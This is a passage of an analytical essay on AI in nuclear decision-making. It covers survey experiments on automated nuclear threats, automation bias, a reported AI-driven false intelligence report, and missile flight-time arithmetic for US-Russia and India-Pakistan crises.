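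*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) discusses present-day AI in terms of Schelling's "little black box", which launches on its own. Schelling reasoned that the more automatic the box is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions", but that it also "automatically engulfs us both in war" if the wrong combination of events comes up. Johnson adds that a target might find it less humiliating to back down before a mechanism than before a rival's will. Even so, he concludes that the risk of inadvertent war outweighs any bargaining advantage.

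The psychology of revenge, which Johnson also discusses, weakens the case for using a machine to make retaliation believable. Hitting back after a nuclear attack wouldn't save anyone, yet research on revenge suggests that leaders would readily do it. An enemy considering destroying a country's cities therefore already has good reason to expect the survivors to retaliate. A machine does the most to make a threat believable when a person would have good reason not to carry it out, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over a piece of conquered land. Automation would therefore be most useful for aggression, the possibility Schwartz and Horowitz set out to examine.

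The credibility argument also favours a simple machine over a sophisticated one. An AI that could weigh the whole situation, as on the top rung of the ladder, might judge a launch pointless, and a rival could hope for that just as it would with a human leader. An off switch causes a similar problem. Lowther and McGiffin's system might guarantee retaliation if the president were killed, but it would do much less to bind a president who was still alive. The adversary knows that the president can return the system to manual mode and back down.

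### The Estonia experiments

No state is on record as using automated nuclear threats to get its way, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument with survey experiments in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published the results in the journal International Organization in January 2026.

The scenario is set in 2030, when Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Putin has publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions,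 British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is switched on.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 British citizens each read one of these versions. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said how strongly they would support or oppose crossing it. The estimated chance was 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. Twenty per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept the decision.

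Both results fit the theory, but a leader thinking of copying Putin would also want to know that support for crossing the line stayed between 42 and 47 per cent. If a real government crossed it, the machine would carry out the launch its builder had hoped would never happen.

Automation also added more than 13 points to the perceived chance that Russia would launch by mistake while NATO stayed behind the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear might help the side making the threat, because a frightened target may prefer to back down. But the arithmetic assumed that giving way removes the danger, and an automated system could still strike by mistake afterwards. Fear of accidents therefore favours backing down only if doing so gets the system switched off sooner. Suppose the target thinks the system has a 27 per cent chance of striking if NATO intervenes and a 13 per cent chance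 of striking by mistake if NATO stays out. Giving way then lowers the risk by only 14 points. If a strike counts as a loss of 100, that reduction is worth 14, which is less than the 20 the target would give up, so the target stands firm.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to raise military spending and more opposed to nuclear disarmament. It had no significant effect on any of these. They think any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people, leaving little room for change. For a state considering automation, this would mean milder political consequences than they had predicted.

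They ran a second experiment on about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, with milder wording. The automated version had originally stated that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. A real system might include an override, so they cut that sentence and the matching one about Putin. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible and more prone to accidents. They were also less willing to cross the line, but that difference was no longer statistically significant. With the milder wording, automation therefore had a weaker effect on what people would do than on what they believed.

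The third experiment, in October 2024, used the milder wording on 117 members of the British parliament. Because the group was small, each member saw both versions, in random order. Support for crossing the red line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a statistically significant difference. But the MPs didn't find the automated threat any more credible, putting the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases. They put the risk of an accident at a little over a quarter for both, with no significant difference.

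Some MPs backed down when the threat was automated, although MPs on average found it no more believable. This doesn't fit well with the theory that automation makes a target back down by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have chosen the safer course. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters.

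Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment gives no way to choose between them. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is also only ten or eleven people. The MPs saw both versions, which may have encouraged them to answer differently, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which this kind of design gave reliable results. Together, the three experiments give fairly good evidence that automation makes a nuclear threat more frightening to the British public, but much weaker evidence that it would change what a government does.

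### Would it work on a real rival?

All the respondents were targets of the threat. Their answers suggest what a leader might gain from an automatic system, but nobody asked leaders whether they would build one. Dan Reiter's evidence that states avoid tying their own hands suggests that most wouldn't. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) likewise write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, that most leaders are unlikely to take such an extreme step. They think the temptation is greatest for a state that fears losing its leadership in a first strike, expects a rapid conventional defeat, or is already losing on the battlefield.

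A rival would also have to believe that the automatic system was switched on. In the experiments, respondents were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed this. A real government would have to prove it, and could hardly publish the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If claiming to have an automatic system brings the same advantage as having one, a government would do better to bluff and avoid the danger. A rival could realize this and doubt the claim.

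Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a rival doesn't need to be certain the machine is on. In the earlier example, the chance of a strike is 27 per cent if the machine is on and 15 per cent if it is off, so the rival's overall estimate passes the 20 per cent threshold only if it thinks the machine is more than about 42 per cent likely to be on. Partial belief can therefore be enough, but in this example a faint suspicion wouldn't be. They think a claim would be easier to believe from a leader who is desperate, who is known to distrust his army, or who has publicly staked his reputation on it. Intelligence from spies or intercepted messages might show that the claim is true or that it is false.

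Schwartz and Horowitz call automatic launch incredibly dangerous and advise NATO countries to avoid it because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation. They also describe the effects they found as "modest". They want nuclear states to strengthen their second-strike forces, which would remove one motive for building such systems, and they suggest threatening sanctions against any state caught developing one. They would also like a binding agreement against automated launch, although they admit that compliance might be impossible to check. Until then, they want NATO to use war games to practise its response to an automated threat.

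It is also unclear whether the findings apply to South Asia, since none of the participants were Indian or Pakistani. Schwartz and Horowitz do compare their scenario to the 1999 Kargil War, when Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back, and scholars who doubt the value of nuclear threats treat Kargil as a failed attempt at nuclear blackmail.

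The British respondents were deciding whether to risk a nuclear strike for an ally. In another conflict like Kargil, an Indian government would be deciding about land it regards as its own, so it would probably put a higher value on standing firm. If that value were 50 instead of 20, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and a rise from 15 to 27 per cent would not change the decision.

Pakistan's main nuclear threat is to use its weapons if an Indian invasion puts the country's survival at risk. India may already believe this threat, because a Pakistani leader in that position would have little left to lose. If so, the perceived chance of a strike could be high enough to deter India with a human in charge, and Pakistan would gain little from automating the launch decision. Automation would help Pakistan most when the stakes were too low for India to expect a human leader to carry out the threat,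 but India would still be willing to back down if it believed the threat.

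## The case that leaders will decide in name only

A president could give every launch order in person and still decide very little, because software may already have picked the reports he sees, set the level of alarm and ranked the options. People who take this view think the debate over automatic launch focuses on the last minute of a process that AI could influence from the start.

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) is by Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, the same writer who opposes giving AI the decision itself. They write that today's AI could cause a nuclear war even if people "nominally remain in charge". It wouldn't have to launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm. Leaders already struggle to grasp what a nuclear war would mean, and AI can send them information faster than they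 can absorb it. Some of that information may be false, and some may be accurate but lack context.

In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They warn that over time people may mistake an algorithm's suggestion for their own judgement. An officer who made this mistake could sincerely tell an inquiry that he had made up his own mind.

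AI is already present in some of the systems around these decisions, though it is hard to tell how much it matters there. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) found signs of it in Chinese early-warning radars, in American planning and equipment diagnostics, and in Indian threat-evaluation tools. The paper relied heavily on technical, media and industry reports because governments publish so little. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, as relayed by Futurism, that as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

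### From a satellite image to a launch order

Slovic and Lin imagine a military exercise that begins with AI correctly detecting mobile missile launchers on the move. A worried official wonders what the other side is preparing. Suppose the crisis then develops as follows.

The software has searched several thousand satellite images and passed forty to an analyst, who has time to check only those. The rest include pictures from last spring of the same launchers leaving the same garrison for a routine exercise. The analyst can catch an image that the software flagged by mistake, but nobody reviews the images it left out, so omissions are the first errors that are hard to reverse.

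Next, a language model drafts a summary that describes the movement as consistent with launch preparations. The movement is also consistent with an exercise, or with a rival hiding its launchers because it fears an attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely here. A model trained on peacetime data may classify almost anything a frightened rival does as abnormal.

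One service then quotes the summary in its own report, an ally's intelligence agency repeats it, and a second AI tool, asked for an overview, finds three documents that agree. Suppose the chance of an attack was 1 per cent beforehand, and that the original finding is ten times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The finding multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by ten, which raises the chance to about 9 per cent. If officials treat the three documents as independent, they multiply the odds by ten three times and reach about 91 per cent. Human reporting chains have always been prone to this mistake. AI summaries of other AI summaries make it quicker to commit, and harder to notice because each version is worded differently.

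At 91 per cent, commanders raise the alert level, and bombers leave their bases. The rival sees this and moves more launchers, this time because it expects an attack. If an analyst now finds the original error, correcting the summary will not undo the rival's preparations, which are real evidence for the conclusion the software reached by mistake.

Meanwhile, planning software ranks the possible responses, and the staff take the top three to the president. All three are strikes of different sizes. Telephoning the rival's leader ranked seventh. The president can ask for that option, but he would have to think of it himself with only a few minutes left. He orders the smallest strike, and because a person actively made that decision, the arrangement still has a human in the loop.

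### How the list of options changes the choice

Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment that shows how much the last of these steps could matter. Nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a large city would end the war sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Support was 31.6 per cent in the first group and 27.6 per cent in the second. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

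Participants then saw both strikes side by side and chose again. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for some kind of nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. If preferences had stayed fixed, the total should not have gone much above 32 per cent, since hardly anyone would accept a strike that killed 2 million people but refuse one that killed 100,000.

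Some of the rise may have come from participants reconsidering, because they were answering for a second time. They were also members of the public, not wartime leaders. No AI took part, and a human staff could draw up the same list. But every figure the participants read was true within the scenario, so the result supports Slovic and Lin's claim that more accurate software wouldn't be enough to protect a leader's judgement. They add that a Pentagon review meant to give the president "more options" could make nuclear use more likely.

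### The Chinese ship

Part of this sequence seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report had circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, according to the passages of the CNN story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war".

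Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, stresses that the chatbot misled the military under direct human supervision. The analyst, the officers who passed the report on and the people who planned the boarding could all have questioned it. But the report was apparently passed on without the fact most likely to make them do so, that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Keeping track of which information came from AI may be hard, because different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, according to US officials who spoke to CNN, as recounted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

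The episode also gives some support to the opposite view, because people found the mistake and stopped. But they were planning their own operation and could delay it, while a president who believes missiles are on the way has only minutes to decide.

The public evidence comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Three Democratic senators have asked for investigations. Their letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

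### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers were studying automation bias in the laboratory long before chatbots. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Similar errors occur in the imagined crisis, where nobody checked the images and everybody repeated the summary.

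Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to a military decision in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer and could change it after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and whether participants were told that the aid was competent or well tested.

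The participants were ordinary people whose mistakes had no terrible consequences, so the results don't show how a nuclear commander would behave. A warning officer who trains constantly on one system probably resembles the experienced participants. A head of government who has used a chatbot and sat through a few briefings may be closer to those who knew a little. Leaders also tend to practice less than their officers, and a president who skips the regular nuclear exercises never learns when the software tends to be wrong.

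Commanders may want this kind of advice anyway. Futurism quotes one person who had heard combatant commanders, the officers who run American operations in each region, ask for something that could draw on all of a war game's results during a crisis.

### Pressure from conventional weapons

AI could push a leader towards a launch without entering the nuclear command system. If an opponent's AI helps conventional weapons find and hit mobile launchers, radars and command posts, the leader has more to lose by waiting, so he needs to be less certain of an attack before it makes sense to launch. He still makes the decision, and may make it sensibly, but the opponent's AI has influenced it.

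Su and colleagues note that AI-guided Ukrainian drones have already damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. These attacks put serious pressure on Russia, but it did not respond with nuclear weapons. Still, nuclear-armed states are adjusting their doctrines to non-nuclear threats. France acknowledged in 2017 that incidents in cyberspace or outer space could cross the nuclear threshold, and in 2024 Russia revised its doctrine on nuclear use against a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear-armed one.

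South Asian writers have the same worry, and the distances there are much shorter. Su and colleagues, citing an article by Z. Kazmi for the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, report that the BrahMos cruise missiles India fired at Pakistan in May 2025 had AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see a significant incentive for Pakistan to use AI to speed up its own response. Again drawing on Pakistani analysts, they also link India's AI-assisted missile defences to Pakistan's work on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads.

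The lack of time in this example came from the missile's speed and the short distance, so the example shows less about AI than it seems to. A BrahMos with older guidance would have caused much the same alarm. AI matters more for accuracy, because a missile that reliably recognises a launcher or the entrance to a bunker threatens Pakistan's ability to retaliate in a way that speed alone does not.

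A promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear launches does not limit this pressure, because the promise does not cover conventional weapons. Saalman points out that the United States speaks of "human control" over nuclear decisions but only of "human judgement" over conventional force, and that this difference causes problems with aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.

### Distrust, better information and human advisers

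One objection is that people also distrust machines, as the least experienced participants did in Horowitz and Kahn's study. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist whom Su and colleagues cite, expects people to doubt the decisions of opaque AI in an emergency if it is used in systems such as nuclear control. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that hostile users of simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

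This objection weakens the prediction that leaders will simply obey the software, but it doesn't show that they would be in control. A president who doubts the picture on his screen may have no other way to find out where the launchers are, and he could doubt a message cancelling the alarm as easily as the alarm.

Better information might also slow a crisis down. Agahi thinks AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argued that better reconnaissance would give decision makers more credible information when rivals distrust each other and can't easily guess each other's intentions. In the imagined crisis, software could have ended the alarm in its first hour by finding last spring's pictures of the exercise.

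This is a good argument for using AI on factual matters that an analyst can check, such as whether a garrison emptied at the same time last year, but it is weaker for forecasts of what a rival will do next. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, again wants AI to forecast how a conflict might escalate but not make the decision. His rule leaves the final order to a human, but Slovic and Lin worry about the forecast that comes before it, which could be the main reason a president gives the order.

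The hardest objection to this argument is that advisers have always filtered what leaders see. Human staff already choose and simplify the options in the president's briefcase. If control requires a leader to examine the raw evidence and consider every alternative, no president has ever had it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise predicts that the danger will come from people.

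So the claim has to be that AI would leave leaders with less control than they have now. It might, because a president can now ask a general how he knows something, notice that he hesitates and send for another who disagrees. Copies of one model in several departments will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will look like confirmation. But human advisers flatter, protect their own services and hide bad news, and software may do less of that. The overall effect on leaders' control probably depends on whether AI replaces independent advisers or gives them one more source to argue about.

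### Telling real control from nominal control

A record of leaders approving 99 per cent of the software's recommendations would not by itself show that they were deciding in name only, because the software might have been right 99 per cent of the time. An exercise could test this by including some deliberately false recommendations. If officers accepted 95 per cent of the sound recommendations and 90 per cent of the false ones, they would mostly be approving whatever the software recommended, whereas if they accepted only 20 per cent of the false ones, they would be exercising judgement.

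Exercises could test the list of options in a similar way. Teams would receive the same facts but with the options in a different order, such as with waiting first instead of seventh. If their decisions followed the order, the person or software that set it would hold much of the power. Exercises could also measure how long an officer needs to trace a claim back to the sensor data behind it, since a leader with ten minutes to decide cannot rely on a check that takes forty. A state could also run the same exercise with the software switched off to see whether its staff can still produce a warning assessment and a set of options.

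Governments could add all of this to exercises they already hold, though they would probably keep the results secret. Saalman finds that China and the United States differ so much in what they disclose about nuclear command that it is hard to judge at which stages humans would have control. For now, outsiders learn mostly from leaks like the one about the Chinese ship, which are a skewed sample because an AI error that nobody catches may never be recognized as one.

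## How much time leaders have, and whether AI could save any

Lowther and McGiffin want an automatic system because they think a president could run out of time, and Pakistani generals describe a much tighter squeeze in South Asia. In May 2026 Lieutenant General Nauman Zakaria told a security conference in Singapore that reaction times between India and Pakistan had shrunk from minutes to seconds, according to ThePrint's *Why compressed nuclear decision times should worry both India and Pakistan* (2026). Whether a machine would help depends on where the time goes. A leader can use whatever remains of the missile's flight time after everything else that has to happen before it lands:

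*decision time* = *flight time* − (*detection* + *assessment* + *conferring* + *transmission* + *launch*)

Launch time matters only if the state wants to fire weapons that the incoming missiles would otherwise destroy. Giving the decision to a machine would cut decision time to almost nothing and remove the need to confer. It couldn't change the incoming missiles' flight time, when sensors first detect them, or how long the state's own missiles take to leave the ground.

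### Half an hour from Russia

A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) summarises Bruce Blair's reconstruction of the American response, based on interviews with former NORAD officers. Satellites detect the launch and ground staff pass on the data in under a minute. NORAD takes three minutes to judge whether the warning is real. Bringing in the senior officers, the defence secretary and the president takes another four to six, and by then radar may or may not have confirmed the attack. After the president decides, sending the order takes about two minutes, firing the silo missiles about three, and getting them safely away from their bases a few more. That leaves the president about ten minutes to decide. Blair gave the same figure, as an upper limit, in *The Japan Times* (2017).

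In Blair's account, the Russian procedure gives the leadership only three minutes to decide. Russian missiles would leave their silos about 20 minutes after the American launch, which leaves a margin of ten minutes in case something goes wrong.

Missiles fired from submarines near the coast can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, when the president would barely have joined the call on the American timetable. Strategic Air Command saw this problem early. A 1968 official history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), suggests that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to submarine missiles aimed at American silos.

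Deliberation takes up about a third of a missile's flight time from Russia, so a machine could save the most time there. But the United States needs that time less than almost any other country does, because its submarines can retaliate later. A critique from the Carter administration, in the same collection, accepted that a president could decide within minutes but held that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

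Congress later asked for a study of how to give presidents more time. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, agreed that survivable forces reduce the urgency. They still advised keeping the ability to launch promptly, because they thought it helps deter an attack and gives the president options in extreme circumstances. Their suggestions for easing the pressure included better training for advisers, clearer displays of information, and earlier recognition that an adversary was preparing to attack. AI might help most with early recognition, since detecting preparations a day ahead would give leaders far more time than saving a minute after launch.

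### Five to eight minutes in South Asia

The 581 kilometres from Pakistan's Sargodha air base to New Delhi are only about 7 per cent of a typical intercontinental range. The flight time doesn't fall in the same proportion, because a missile built for a shorter distance also flies more slowly. For the path that needs the least speed, the approximation that Mian and colleagues use reduces to

*time in free flight* ≈ √(2*d* / *g*)

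where *d* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 581 kilometres this gives about 345 seconds. A minute for the powered ascent and another for re-entry bring the total to roughly eight minutes. An Indian missile from Agra would reach Lahore in about the same time, while one from near Karachi would need about 13 minutes to reach Thiruvananthapuram in the far south of India.

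An attacker can shorten the flight time by firing the missile on a lower path, called a depressed trajectory. Mian and colleagues calculated that a missile on such a path could cover about 611 kilometres in 312 seconds without rising above 54 kilometres.

A radar can't detect a missile until the missile climbs above the horizon. Mian and colleagues used the Israeli-made Green Pine radar, which India had bought, as their model and estimated that it would first detect the low-flying missile 87 seconds after launch. Determining where the missile was going would take about 20 seconds more, for a total of roughly 110 seconds, leaving about 190 before impact. An infrared satellite would add only half a minute to a minute of warning, whereas it added several minutes for the superpowers.

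Neither India nor Pakistan publishes a timetable for the remaining steps, so the South Asian columns below use the American figures for assessment, transmission and launch. These columns overstate the time leaders would have to decide, because they allow no time for finding the leaders or getting the missiles clear of their bases.

| Minutes | Russia to United States | Sargodha to New Delhi, ordinary path | About 600 km, low path |
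|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Detection and tracking | under 1 | about 2 | about 2 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Conferring | 4 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Transmission | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Launch | 3, plus a few to get clear | 3 | 3 |
| **Left for the decision** | **about 10** | **about −2** | **about −5** |

In the South Asian cases, assessing the warning and sending the order already take longer than the time available, so a machine that replaced only the leader's decision would not help. It would have to do the other two steps as well. If it did both instantly, it would have about three minutes to spare for a missile on the ordinary path and about ten seconds for one on the low path.

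Those savings would leave people less time to catch mistakes. During an American false alarm in 1980, NORAD took eight minutes, instead of the usual three, to establish that no attack was under way. A missile can fly from Sargodha to New Delhi in that time. Scientific American notes that geese can cause false alarms on radar and that reflected sunlight can cause them on satellites. An AI might well dismiss the geese faster than an officer would, but speed wouldn't help it recognize false data like the 1979 training tape.

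Mian and colleagues conclude that there would be "no time at all for consultations" and that any response would have to be "predetermined and automatic". They describe two such responses. A state can decide in advance to launch on warning, which they think would make an accidental nuclear war more likely than it was between the superpowers. Or it can decide in advance to absorb the attack and consider its response afterwards. Because this second policy needs no machine, their conclusion does not by itself support putting a machine in charge, although someone who wants that could quote it.

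### Cruise and hypersonic missiles

Ballistic missiles climb to where radar can detect them, but cruise missiles fly under power within the atmosphere, often close to the ground. South Asian Voices' *Launching an Expanded Missile Flight Test Notification Regime* describes cruise missiles as harder to track and intercept. India's supersonic BrahMos can reach Pakistani territory in two to five minutes, according to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, while Pakistan's slower cruise missiles need ten to fifteen minutes to reach India. Pakistan therefore gets much less warning of a cruise missile attack than India does. The Pakistani think tank CISS puts the flight time between the two countries at under three minutes, which is plausible for a BrahMos fired from near the border but not for the ballistic missiles in the table.

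Khan, Masood and Saqib (2025), writing in a Pakistani defence journal, warn that hypersonic missiles shorten response times and could lead to pre-emptive nuclear strikes. Their speed matters less than it might seem over South Asian distances, because a missile cruising at six times the speed of sound would need between five and six minutes to cover 600 kilometres, slightly longer than a ballistic missile on a low path. The hypersonic missile would be harder to shoot down, and its ability to manoeuvre would make its target harder to predict.

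Khan and colleagues' other worry, about dual-capable missiles, is harder to dismiss. These missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the radar return contains no information about which one is coming. Faster software doesn't help with this, because it could only estimate from context, as an officer would.

### The missile that India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements and concludes that the missile was very likely a BrahMos. Pakistan's air force reported detecting a fast object near Sirsa, 104 kilometres inside India, at 18:43:43. The object flew south-west, turned north-west, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near Mian Channu at 18:50:29. It carried no warhead and injured nobody.

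By its own account, Pakistan had almost seven minutes between detecting the missile and its impact. It didn't fire back or try to shoot the missile down, and officers said they follow different procedures in peacetime and in war. But Pakistan suspended all flights for nearly six hours and reportedly kept front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March.

Indian officials dispute the Pakistani tracking. They placed the launch near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first reported the missile. At the speed of a BrahMos, that would mean Pakistani radar missed roughly the first three minutes. Pakistan also reported that the missile flew at two and a half to three times the speed of sound, but its figures of 124 kilometres in 3 minutes 46 seconds over Pakistan give an average of about 550 metres a second, which is much slower. The missile may have lost speed near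 the end. Still, any automatic system would have had to work from this data.

India's defence ministry first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) reported. Officials later blamed human error, and the air force dismissed three officers. When one of them challenged his dismissal, a government lawyer told the court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. Khalid Kidwai, the former head of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, has called the launch a deliberate test of Pakistan's reactions. CISS's *Crisis by Confusion* repeats this view, but India's court of inquiry does not support it.

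The most important delay in 2022 was in India's communication with Pakistan, not in anyone's decision-making. According to Pakistani officials, India never used the military hotline to warn them, and it made no public statement for two days. A phone call in the first minute would have given Pakistan better information than any analysis of the missile's track. A dead-hand system designed to respond only after nuclear explosions would not have reacted to the missile. For a system set to launch on warning, people would have had to write a rule before the accident for handling a single unidentified missile on a strange course.

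### May 2025

Three years later, India deliberately fired missiles at Pakistan. It blamed Pakistan for an attack on 22 April 2025 in which gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India's conventional strikes began in May, and the two sides exchanged fire for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), India widened and intensified its responses to terrorism over the three crises between 2016 and 2025, and Pakistan retaliated more forcefully in 2025 than in 2019.

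Some of the strikes came close to Pakistan's nuclear forces. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, used repair contracts to identify damaged bases. These include Masroor, which houses some of the Mirage squadrons they consider most likely to have a nuclear role, and the Sargodha complex, which has a missile training garrison and underground facilities. Local videos suggested an explosion in the Kirana Hills, a part of that complex with a long history in the nuclear programme. India's air force denied aiming at the hills.

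On 10 May Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority. The defence minister first played the meeting down and then denied it had taken place. In a study quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, Christopher Clary found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between the two countries and judged that nuclear war was not imminent.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister and a former interior minister, claimed that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile heading for the Nur Khan air base was nuclear. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* quotes him, and The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) takes the remark from a video on an X account. Both outlets are Indian. Sanaullah was speaking nearly two months after the strike and had an obvious interest in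 making India look reckless. Pakistan has published no radar data to support him.

The number is physically plausible, though. If a BrahMos flies 50 metres above flat ground towards a radar on a 20-metre mast, the curve of the earth hides it until it is about 41 kilometres away. At 2.8 times the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about 43 seconds. A radar nearer the border or on an aircraft would detect it sooner, as would any radar if the missile flew higher.

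Even if Sanaullah's figure is right, it measures how long Pakistan had to guess what kind of warhead the missile carried, not how long it had to decide on a nuclear launch. Pakistan could wait, and after 45 seconds the explosion showed what kind of warhead it was. The one useful fact an AI would have had for guessing was that every missile India had fired in the conflict so far was conventional, and the officers on duty knew that too. It is doubtful that the BrahMos could carry a nuclear warhead. The US Air Force's intelligence centre lists it as conventional, while CISS argues that its payload is large enough for a compact nuclear device.

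### What Pakistan could launch in time

Pakistan's sensors would give an automatic system little useful information. Mian and colleagues found in 2003 that neither India nor Pakistan had satellites able to detect a launch. Pakistan has since acquired imaging satellites, but three of them pass over any given place at about the same local time on each visit, according to NDTV's *India's New Surveillance Challenge From Pakistan Lies 500 Km Above Earth*. They can photograph preparations at an Indian base, but they can't watch continuously for a launch.

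The weapons themselves are a bigger obstacle. Samar Mubarakmand, who led Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, said in 2013 that a warhead is "assembled only at the eleventh hour" and that its three or four parts are kept in different places until then. The 2025 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted all of Pakistan's roughly 170 warheads as stored, according to Dawn. Pakistan doesn't publish how long it would take to bring the parts together, fit the warhead and set up the launcher. But driving the parts 30 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour would take half an hour, longer than any missile flight between India and Pakistan.

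If warheads are really kept this way, an automatic launch system would have nothing ready to launch in a surprise attack. To use one, Pakistan would have to keep some weapons assembled and mounted on missiles in peacetime, giving up one of its main protections against accidents and theft.

Mubarakmand's description may be out of date. Most of Pakistan's nuclear-capable missiles now travel on trucks and use solid fuel, so unlike the older Ghauri, they need no fuelling before launch. Pakistan's military calls the short-range Nasr a "quick response system", which is hard to reconcile with storing its parts at several sites. Pakistan also has a reason to keep its weapons closer to launch-ready. According to the Federation of American Scientists, India has increasingly stored its missiles in sealed canisters, which make it possible to keep the warhead attached permanently. Former Indian officials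 have reportedly suggested that some Indian weapons intended for use against Pakistan could be ready within seconds or minutes.

The nuclear decision that Pakistan's leaders would have to make under time pressure may therefore come much earlier, when they decide whether to assemble the weapons and move them out of their garrisons. Mian expects Pakistan to feel that it must be prepared to do this early in every crisis. Leaders would have hours to decide, or days if they read the crisis well, so they would not need a machine that could decide in a second.

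### Hiding the weapons instead of deciding faster

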